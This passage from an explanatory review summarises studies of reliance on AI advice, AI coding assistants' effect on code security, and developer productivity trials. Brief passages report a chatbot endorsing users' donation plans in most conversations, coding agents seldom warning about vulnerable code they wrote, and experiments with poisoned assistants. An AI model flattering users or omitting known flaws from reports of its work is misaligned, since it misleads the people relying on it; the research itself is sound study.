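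However, a simpler measure, the share of steps that were AI-assisted, did distinguish them. It was 16.4% in the one-hour group and 9.7% in the four-hour group (p = 0.03). The averages suggest that the simulation replaced each AI-assisted step with about six human steps in both groups, so most of the difference in scores seems to come from the share of AI-assisted steps. Researchers can calculate that share without simulating what a person would have done.

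A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean that people gave the AI more work. Both groups averaged about the same number of AI-assisted steps (17 and 18), but the one-hour group took fewer steps without AI (132 compared with 157). People in a hurry may have done less testing and polishing. The one-hour group also seems to have used the AI differently, directly reusing its output in 25.6% of the classified interactions, compared with 11.9% for the four-hour group.

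After the task, participants answered ten questions about how their own application worked. People with higher offloading scores understood their code slightly less well, but the correlation (−0.145) could easily be due to chance with 40 people. It strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers left out a cluster of 11 people who had fairly high scores and good understanding, but removing people who don't fit a trend makes the trend look stronger. Five of the 11 said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, so some of them may have been learning from it.

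The experiment cannot show whether m is realistic because all the developers in it used AI. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some developers to build the same applications without AI and counting their steps.

### Students' conversations with ChatGPT

*Do Students Rely on AI?* describes how students used a chatbot, without an experimental comparison. In autumn 2023, 182 students at a US university used ChatGPT-4 in a 30-minute session of quizzes on science, mathematics, economics and public health. The researchers analysed 315 conversations, each about one quiz problem. They had no initial answers from the students, because students often consult a chatbot before they have one.

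The researchers used GPT-4o to classify whether ChatGPT's replies were correct, whether they addressed the student's question, and whether the student followed them. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels in more than 85% of the cases checked. Teaching assistants graded the students' final answers. The table combines the paper's twelve categories.

| ChatGPT's replies | Conversations | Followed | Right if followed | Right if not followed |
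|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) | 65 of 131 (50%) | 35 of 81 (43%) |
| Correct but irrelevant | 47 | 2 (4%) | 1 of 2 | 6 of 45 (13%) |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) | 17 of 30 (57%) | 9 of 26 (35%) |

Students ignored ChatGPT's advice and failed in 22% of the cases where the advice was good (46/212), and followed it and failed in 23% of the cases where it was wrong (13/56). The paper concludes that students did not over-rely on ChatGPT, because there were more failures of the first kind. But ChatGPT also gave far more good advice than wrong advice.

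Students who followed wrong replies did slightly better than those who followed correct ones, although the numbers are too small to take the difference seriously. The labels may also partly explain it, because GPT-4o judged whether ChatGPT had correctly answered the student's question, which was often only part of the quiz problem. In one example, two students asked how heat relates to entropy, and ChatGPT gave both the right formula. One student divided by 293 and got the problem right. The other divided by 20, apparently forgetting to convert the temperature from Celsius to kelvin. The paper classifies the second student as having followed the advice, but its explanation of the example says the student did not, which shows that it can be hard to decide what counts as following advice that covers only part of a problem.

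The study cannot establish whether ChatGPT helped, because students chose when to use it and may have done so mainly for problems they found difficult. Comparing students who followed its advice with those who didn't has the same weakness, because a student who understands the subject may both recognize good advice and apply it correctly. The study also cannot show why 87 students used ChatGPT for only one problem. The paper suggests that a bad first experience or low trust may have discouraged some of them, but they may also have needed no more help. ChatBench randomly assigned which questions people answered with a chatbot, so its results don't depend on when people chose to use one.

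### Better ratings but similar donations

Even with random assignment, people's opinion of a chatbot can be a poor guide to its influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97, told them it was real, and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, with another participant or with nobody. People in the two advice groups first stated an amount, which they could still change. They were told which kind of advisor they would have, but only 64% of those with a human advisor believed they had talked to a person. The donation results were the same when the researchers excluded those who doubted this.

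| | Model | Human | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of advisor (1–7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Rationality of advisor (1–7) | 5.82 | 4.45 | – |
| Average donation (95% interval) | £25.8 (21.9–29.7) | £28.3 (24.5–32.2) | £30.4 (26.2–34.5) |

Participants rated the model much higher than the human advisors and reported that it had changed their minds slightly more. Donations did not differ significantly, but the results don't rule out a modest effect. The test statistic implies that, compared with no advice, talking to the model could have had an effect on the average donation ranging from a decrease of about £10 to an increase of about £1.

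One explanation is that the model and the human advisors suggested similar donations, averaging about £36 when they named a specific amount, which the model did in 64% of conversations and human advisors did in 33%. Participants could therefore trust the model more and follow its advice more closely without donating different amounts on average.

The model also endorsed the participant's plan, openly or by implication, in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. Someone who plans to give £20 and hears that this is a good choice has no reason to change the amount, however much she trusts the advisor. She may even trust the advisor more for agreeing with her. In both groups, participants who found their advisor more agreeable also found it less manipulative.

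Similar averages can also hide changes in individual decisions. If advice led one person to give £10 more and another £10 less, the average would stay the same. To test whether greater trust makes people follow a model more, researchers could have both kinds of advisor recommend the same amount, at a set distance from each participant's initial plan, and compare how far people move towards it.

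## AI coding assistants and the security of code

When a programmer uses an AI assistant, the advice is code that she can accept, edit or ignore. She can usually test whether the code works, but working code can still contain a security flaw. If she accepts such code, she has followed wrong advice, often without any visible sign of the flaw.

### Observing reliance in code

Some assistants show a suggestion in grey text as the programmer types, and software can record whether she accepts it. Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, logged these decisions and also saved each programmer's file every minute, because people often accept a suggestion and later change or delete it. *SWE-chat* (2026) analyses real sessions with coding agents, which are assistants that carry out whole tasks on their own. Only about 60% of the agents' output survived into the saved versions of the projects.

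If the assistant has its own window, researchers can count how often people copy from it. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) did this in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* and also measured edit distance, which is how much of the assistant's closest output would have to change to match the submitted code. Edit distance is a poor guide to security because a tiny edit can make code much more or less secure. For example, the C function sprintf writes text into memory without checking that it fits. Replacing it with snprintf and adding a length limit changes only a few characters but prevents a buffer overflow, a dangerous kind of flaw.

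Researchers can also trace each flaw in the finished code to its source. Perry and colleagues watched screen recordings and labelled each mistake as coming from the AI, the internet, the user or some combination. Sandoval and colleagues matched the code to the AI's logged suggestions.

An insecure code suggestion is not fully comparable to wrong advice in a decision task, because the programmer usually has no initial answer and might have made the same mistake alone. One student in Sandoval's experiment saw a suggestion with a memory error, never accepted it, and still made the same error twice. Programming tasks also have many solutions, each with its own possible flaws, and a line that is safe in one program may be unsafe in another. Researchers therefore need a control group to measure the assistant's effect.

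### Perry's experiment with short security tasks

Perry and colleagues randomly assigned people to solve short programming tasks with or without an AI assistant based on OpenAI's codex-davinci-002 model. After exclusions, 33 people had the assistant and 14 did not. About 85% were students. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours. The researchers dropped one of the six tasks because its wording was too vague.

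| Task (language) | Secure, with AI | Secure, without AI | Insecure, with AI | Insecure, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 36% | 21% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

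The remaining answers had lesser weaknesses or were impossible to judge. In the database task, the assistant often wrote code that put the user's text directly into the database command. This allows SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command where the program expects a name, and the database runs it.

Perry and colleagues conclude that people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code. The results went in that direction in four of the five tasks, but the statistical evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. After the researchers adjusted for people's backgrounds and the number of tests, the assistant had no significant effect on any single task. Across all tasks, people with the assistant had about half the odds of a secure result, with a 95% interval for the odds ratio of roughly 0.28 to 1.02.

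One of the statistically significant results may also rest on a misprint. The paper's text gives the share of participants who wrote database code open to SQL injection as 7% in the control group and 36% in the group with AI (p = 0.041). The paper's table gives 21% for the control group, and only that figure makes the group's results add up to 100%. With 21%, the difference could easily be due to chance (p of about 0.3).

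On every task, people with the assistant were on average more confident that their answers were secure than people without it. Among those with the assistant, people who gave secure answers trusted it less than people who gave insecure ones. On the file task, their average trust ratings were 1.5 and 4.0 respectively, although only four of the 33 gave a secure answer.

Some people may have done worse because they copied more of the assistant's output. In the database task, people without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs, while those with experience copied 7%. Across tasks, 87% of secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced. Editing may have removed flaws, but people who know about security may simply edit more. Nobody directly copied the assistant's output in the C task, where it often answered in the wrong language. This may be why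 the assistant did no clear harm there.

### Sandoval's experiment in C

Sandoval and colleagues gave students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand and can easily make dangerous mistakes. They randomly assigned 105 students to work with or without suggestions from code-cushman-001, a weaker OpenAI model than the one in Perry's study. Of these, 58 submitted code, 29 in each group. Three researchers read the submissions together, without knowing which group each came from, and marked each flaw they found.

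The researchers mainly tested whether the assistant made code worse by more than a tolerable margin, rather than whether the groups differed. Medical researchers use the same approach when they check a drug for side effects. The margin in this study was 10% of the control group's rate. If unaided students made 10 severe flaws per 100 lines, for example, assisted students would have to make fewer than 11. The evidence that assisted students stayed within the margin was statistically significant for functions that compiled (p = 0.04) and narrowly missed significance for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06).

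The researchers also had the model write the whole program alone and checked five of its solutions by hand. The table covers functions that compiled.

| | Functions | Severe flaws | Flaws per function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students without AI | 139 | 290 | 2.09 |
| Students with AI | 204 | 451 | 2.21 |
| Model alone | 49 | 99 | 2.02 |

The unit of measurement affects the result. Students with AI had fewer severe flaws per line than the control group, but 6% more per function and 56% more in total. The total is higher mainly because the AI group completed 47% more functions. To finish the same program, the control group would have had to write the missing functions, which would have added more flaws.

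Suggestions accounted for 34% of the assisted group's lines and 36% of its flaws, so the model's code was about as flawed as the students' own. The students' code and the model's also influenced each other, because the model continued whatever code it was given. Of 24 students whose files contained one type of memory error, 17 first encountered it in a suggestion. The other seven first made the error themselves, and the model then suggested it to five of them.

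### Why the two results differ

The type of task is a likelier explanation for the different results than a gap in expertise, since both experiments relied mostly on students. Perry's Python and JavaScript tasks depended on knowing which library or method is safe, and someone searching the web might find a warning that the assistant left out. Sandoval's students mostly had to remember to check pointers and text lengths, which people forgot with or without the assistant. Perry's one C task, like Sandoval's, showed no clear harm from using the assistant.

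Sandoval's students also had much more time and were given tests to run. Perry and colleagues classified each answer as a whole by its security, while Sandoval and colleagues counted flaws per line. If an assistant adds one flaw to an otherwise secure 100-line program, the program's classification changes under Perry's method, but its flaw rate rises by only 0.01 per line under Sandoval's.

The two results may not conflict, because Perry's interval for the overall effect ranges from large harm to no harm, and Sandoval's result applies to one program in one language. The models in both studies were superseded long ago, so their error rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

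### Trials with newer assistants

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, tested 44 professional developers with GitHub Copilot running on GPT-4o, which is no longer a current model. Each developer completed two Java tasks, one with Copilot and one without. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server, and the other, which was harder, was to get a user's permission to read their Gmail account. The researchers randomized the order of the tasks and which one came with Copilot, and told participants that their code would be assessed for security.

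On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 people with Copilot produced a working program, compared with 10 of 22 without it. No program in either group was fully secure, so that measure cannot be used to tell whether the assistant helped or harmed security. Everyone who set up the encrypted connection failed to check that the server's name matched its certificate. Counts of individual flaws differed little between the groups. Eighteen people with Copilot and 19 without it used an outdated version of the encryption standard or failed to specify one.

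Few participants recognized the problem. They disagreed that they had solved the task securely after 3 of the 44 tasks with Copilot and 8 of the 44 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Part of the problem was that only two participants deliberately raised security with Copilot. One of them asked for a security review, received sound advice about storing access tokens, and submitted the program without acting on it, which is a case of rejecting correct advice. Mousavi and colleagues later reopened 38 of the conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 cases of the encryption-version problem and 42% of the missing name checks. But it neither fixed nor mentioned several flaws in the Gmail programs, so better questions would have solved only some of the problems.

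*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) assigned freelance developers to build part of a website with no AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini, or with the paid version. Each working program was scored from 0 to 5, with one point for each of five common weaknesses it avoided.

| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
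| Working programs | 47 | 41 | 50 |
| Average security score | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Open to SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Open to forged requests from other websites | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Jost and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups, while programming experience significantly improved security. They conclude that Gemini cannot fully replace experience, but their estimates do not show that experience matters more than paid Gemini. Paid Gemini raised the odds of avoiding a weakness by 54% compared with no AI (95% interval 6% to 125%), while about five more years of experience raised them by 23% (5% to 45%). The effect of paid Gemini lost significance only after a correction for comparing three groups (p = 0.065).

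The groups may also no longer have been comparable, because the researchers excluded 30 of 189 people after assignment for using the wrong tools (14 of them from the free Gemini group) and then scored only the working programs. Even so, SQL injection was less common with AI in this study, the reverse of Perry's result. Newer assistants may handle well-known vulnerabilities safely by default but still omit protections that nobody asks for, such as protection against forged requests.

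Other researchers have planted flaws in the assistant's suggestions. Jost and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Oh and colleagues in which 30 professionals were more likely to write insecure code with a tool that attackers had supposedly "poisoned". In another experiment, Serafini and colleagues manipulated ChatGPT's answers. Developers often trusted insecure suggestions, such as an outdated way of protecting passwords, but reminders and guidelines about security reduced their use of insecure code. Like other experiments with planted errors, these do not measure how often a real assistant would make bad suggestions.

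### Coding agents

There is little randomized evidence on people working with current coding agents, and the nearest user study is observational. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then watched them program with Gemini CLI, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the engineers put a security requirement in the first prompt, even though the interview should have made them more alert than usual and some had just described the relevant risk in it. Because the study had no control group, it cannot show whether the agent made their code less secure.

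*SWE-chat* reports that "vibe-coded" changes, which agents write almost entirely, introduced flaws at about 3.8 times the rate of changes written by people alone and 3.2 times the rate of changes that people and agents wrote together. An automatic scanner detected the flaws. The work was not assigned at random, so people may have given agents quick prototypes or kinds of software in which such flaws are common anyway. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of the publicly deployed applications it examined. That figure needs to be compared with the rate for applications written without AI, many of which also have vulnerabilities.

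### Tests without users

Many of the best-known figures on insecure AI code come from tests in which no person reviews or edits the output. An early study by Pearce and colleagues found security flaws in about 40% of Copilot's suggestions for programs chosen because they are prone to such flaws. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found that more than 70% of the agent-written code that worked correctly contained exploitable vulnerabilities.

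*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested more recent agents, including ones running on Claude Opus 5.5. Insecure code already in a project could lead them to write more of it, much as the assistant in Sandoval's experiment repeated students' mistakes in its suggestions. The agents could often find flaws in their own code when asked to review it. Before being asked, however, only Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 ever warned about such flaws in their closing message, and they did so for a small fraction of their vulnerable programs.

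As with ChatBench, a test without users poorly predicts what people achieve with the same model. A programmer might notice a flaw or ask for a review, but she might also add flaws or remove a protection that gets in her way. She is less likely to look for a problem because the warnings are missing.

### What a good trial would record

Any evaluation of AI advice needs three scores. For code, these are the security of what people write without the assistant, of the assistant's raw suggestions, and of what people submit after using it. Suppose that 30% of programs are secure without the assistant and 20% of its raw programs are. If 20% of submitted programs are secure, people are probably passing on most of the assistant's flaws. If 28% are, they are catching or avoiding many of those flaws, though the assistant still slightly reduces security. A result of 35% would be complementarity, since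 people using the assistant would do better than either people or the assistant alone. A benchmark measures only the raw suggestions, and a trial that leaves them out cannot distinguish a good assistant from a poor one with careful users.

The raw suggestions should include both those participants saw and those the assistant produces from a standard prompt. Comparing the two would show how much security people lose through the way they write prompts. Mousavi's follow-up prompts come close to this comparison. Sandoval's experiment measured all three kinds of code, but a fixed procedure generated its model-alone programs, so they were not the suggestions that students saw.

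*How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) proposes giving people and models identical instructions and running all the code in the same environment. The paper's software also checks that a program works before scoring its security. This check prevents an empty file from counting as secure, but it can bias a trial if the assistant helps more people finish. Suppose 45 of 100 unaided programmers finish and 20 of their programs are secure, while 91 of 100 assisted programmers finish and 30 of their programs are secure. The secure share of working programs is then 44% in the unaided group and 33% in the assisted group, even though the assisted group wrote a larger number of secure programs. The extra finishers may be weaker programmers who would otherwise have submitted nothing.

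Researchers can avoid this bias by also reporting the share of all assigned participants who submitted a working, secure program. In this example, that share rises from 20% to 30%. Among participants who remained in the analysis of Perry's database task, the share was 24% with the assistant and 43% without it.

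## AI coding assistants and perceived productivity

A programmer decides when to use an AI assistant partly by how much time she thinks it saves. If she misjudges that, she will use it on the wrong tasks. Suppose it saves her 20 minutes on each task in unfamiliar code but adds 15 minutes to each task in code she knows well. In a week with four unfamiliar tasks and six familiar ones, she saves 80 minutes by using it only for the unfamiliar ones. If she believes it always helps and uses it for all ten, she loses 10 minutes (80 − 90).

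### METR's trial with experienced developers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) compared what developers believed about AI with how long their work took. The researchers work at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

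Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time. They completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed, and reported how long each took, including time spent on changes after another developer had reviewed the code.

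Because developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not make them look faster by leading them to split their work into smaller pieces. The trial measured

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

In the raw averages, tasks took 34% longer when AI was allowed, but those tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. After adjusting for this, Becker and colleagues estimated that AI made tasks take 19% longer. METR (2026) gives the interval for this estimate as 2% to 39%.

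| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

### How far off the developers were

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it and later believed they had needed 80. The measured figure was 119 minutes, with an interval of 102 to 139. Because the lower end is barely a slowdown and one of the researchers' alternative methods gave a somewhat wider interval, the trial is only moderate evidence that AI slowed these developers down. It is much stronger evidence that AI did not save them 20% of their time, since even 102 minutes is well above 80.

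If a developer spends 119 minutes on a task with AI and thinks AI saved her 20%, she must believe the task would have taken 149 minutes without it (119/0.8). She has to guess that time because she never observed it. Developers could, however, tell which tasks would take longer, since their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

The developers could hardly have corrected their estimates from their own experience in the trial, because each completed only about 15 tasks, and tasks vary a lot in length. If one developer's tasks varied as much as those in the whole trial, an AI with no effect could appear to cut her times by up to about 45% or raise them by up to about 85%, so she would not notice a 19% slowdown. Chance variation can therefore explain why the developers were still optimistic after the trial, but not why they were too optimistic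 on average, since it would make some too optimistic and others too pessimistic.

### Why AI may have slowed them down

Developers were free to stop using AI whenever it slowed them down. Becker and colleagues point out that if developers had noticed the slowdown and cared only about speed, allowing AI should not have made them slower. They examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One is over-optimism, which may have led developers to use AI too much. Over-optimism would explain why they kept using AI, but not why it slowed them down.

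The other four causes are that the developers knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI's output was often unusable, and the AI lacked the undocumented knowledge that developers build up over years. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to AI code. In screen recordings of tasks with AI, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. The slowdown also seemed larger on the kinds of task they knew best, although the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

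Some developers may have accepted slower work because it was easier. Several said working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Preferring easier work is reasonable, but these developers also thought AI was making them faster.

Lack of practice is another possible cause. The only developer with more than 50 hours of experience in Cursor seemed to work faster with AI. After publication, a second developer reported having over 100 hours of experience. Including that person's slower results brought the estimated effect of AI on experienced users' speed to about zero, but two people are too few to settle whether practice matters.

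### The second trial and the tasks that went missing

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code. It covered 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%) and the new ones an estimated 4% less (−15% to +9%), but both intervals include zero.

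The estimate changed from a 19% slowdown among the 16 developers in the first trial to an 18% time saving among the 10 of them who returned. A rough comparison of the intervals around the two estimates suggests that chance alone would seldom produce such a large change, but the developers who returned may differ from those who didn't.

METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

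A trial can miss much of the time AI saves if developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI cuts four of them to half an hour each and doesn't affect the other six, so the total falls from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. If she withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the total for the remaining seven falls from 14 hours to 12.5, and the measured saving is only 11%.

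For this reason, METR thinks its estimates probably understate the time that AI saves. That follows only if developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up most, since otherwise the missing tasks would be no different from the rest. The first trial showed that developers misjudged the average benefit, but they may still have known which tasks AI helped with more. One participant in the second trial avoided submitting tasks that they guessed would take 2 hours with AI and 20 by hand, and even a large error in those guesses would leave a real saving. It is therefore plausible that METR's estimates are too low, but nobody can work out by how much from what developers say.

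An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates a time saving of about 20%, using assumptions about the missing tasks and developers that deliberately favour AI. The paper does not present this figure as a best guess.

The time records had also become less reliable, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. METR is considering several new designs, each with a drawback. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the tasks would no longer be their own work. Assigning each developer to use AI always or never would also reduce missing tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part.

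### Trials that found gains

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 95 freelance programmers had to write a small web server in JavaScript. About half, chosen at random, could use GitHub Copilot, which in 2022 suggested code as the programmer typed. Participants earned more the faster they finished. Among the 35 people in each group who completed the task, those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 56% less than the 161 minutes the others took (95% interval 21% to 89%). Three of the four authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

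Afterwards, people who had used Copilot estimated that it had raised their productivity by 35% on average. Peng and colleagues conclude that these users underestimated the benefit, the opposite of what happened in METR's trial. This is not certain, because the confidence interval for the real effect includes 35%. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, also guessed 35% on average. The users' estimate may therefore reflect what programmers generally expected from such a tool rather than what they noticed while using it. In METR's trial, too, the developers' estimate changed little with use, from 24% before to 20% after.

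Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied developers doing their ordinary work at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. The companies randomly chose which developers got Copilot first. The researchers counted pull requests, the sets of changes that developers submit for colleagues to review. Across 4,867 developers, using Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%. The estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the electronics manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant by itself.

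This estimate is the effect on developers who used Copilot because the company offered it to them. About 30% to 40% never tried it, so the average effect of offering it was smaller. Another experiment, at Accenture, ended early when layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Including that experiment lowers the overall estimate to 21%.

| | Peng | Cui | Becker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One small web server | Ordinary company work | Own tasks in large open-source projects |
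| Outcome | Time to pass 12 tests | Pull requests per week | Time on tasks defined in advance |
| Tool | Autocomplete, 2022 | Autocomplete, 2022–23 | Mostly chat and agents, early 2025 |
| Result with AI | 56% less time | 26% more pull requests | 19% more time |

The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap between Peng's result and Becker's. Writing a simple web server requires no knowledge of an existing project, and the model's training data probably included many similar programs. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports a randomized trial inside a company in which developers with AI were about 21% faster, but Becker and colleagues class its task as artificial too.

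Experience may also help explain why METR's result differed from Cui's. Less experienced programmers seemed to gain more in both Peng's and Cui's experiments, and METR's developers were experts on their own projects. But many of the developers in Cui's study also knew their company's code well, so familiarity is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The outcome measure may account for some of the rest. If hours and the size of each pull request stayed the same, 26% more pull requests would mean about 21% less time on each (1/1.26 = 0.79). If developers with Copilot split their work into smaller requests, they saved less time than that. Cui and colleagues argue that the typical size of a request stays fairly stable within a company. Time per task can understate the benefit of AI if developers use it to do a more thorough job, as some in METR's trial said they did.

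The oldest tools had the best results, so the age of the tools does not explain the differences in any simple way. Autocomplete offers a few lines that a programmer can check at a glance, while an agent may change several files that she then has to read. Newer tools may therefore have saved more typing but required more checking. METR's second trial suggests that this trade-off had improved by late 2025, and models have advanced considerably since then.

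### From more code to finished software

People may also overestimate the benefit because AI speeds up the most visible part of the job. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied over 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the factor by which developers' output changed after they adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work on their own.

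| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Someone who judged the tools by commits would report a gain of 180%, and someone who judged them by releases would report 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by bottlenecks: people still have to review, combine and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human work, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows. For a single stage in which the two count equally, and both start at 1, this gives

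output = [½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³]^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26% if human work stayed the same.

The study was not randomized. Developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, which would make the tool seem to raise productivity more than it does. The researchers matched people on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and ran the same analysis on tools without AI as a check, but this cannot rule out all such bias. In most of the four app marketplaces they also examined, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

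*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. This study was not randomized either, because developers chose when and how much to use AI. The company nearly reached the target in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept growing as they used it more. The requests also became larger, so developers had not simply raised the count by splitting up their work.

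Human reviewers could not keep up with the pull requests, although each handled about twice as many as before. Within months of the announcement, automated tools were reviewing more requests than people were. Human reviewers also became more likely to approve a request without comment, which may mean they were accepting AI code without checking it closely.

He and colleagues found no increase in changes that developers later had to undo or fix. That is reassuring about faults people notice, but security flaws can stay hidden for much longer.

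The decline in review may be widespread. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), an observational study of 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, found that human reviewers made fewer comments per line of changed code. The decline also occurred in pull requests with no trace of AI, so AI-written code may not be the only cause, although some of those requests probably contained undetected AI code.

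### What self-reports can replace

The "measured" times in METR's first trial were self-reports, because developers recorded how long they had spent on each task. Becker and colleagues checked these times against the length of the screen recordings. For the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 24% by the developers' records and 25% by the recordings. People can therefore report the time they spent quite accurately, at least when they work on one task at a time. The developers were poor at estimating how much time AI had saved, because that also depends on how long the task would have taken without it.

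Surveys are still useful for learning things that only the participants know. METR's time records would not have shown that developers were withholding tasks, or that some found work with AI less tiring. But a survey cannot replace a comparison with unaided work when measuring productivity or quality. In Perry's experiment, people with an assistant were more confident that their code was secure, although it tended to be less secure. As Warren's participants showed, people can also misreport what they relied on.

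A company that wants to know whether AI saves its developers time could have them list tasks in advance, assign AI to a random half of the tasks and record how long each one takes. If tasks varied as much as in METR's first trial, the company would need about 1,100 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% saving. It would also have to persuade developers to include the tasks they least want to do without AI.
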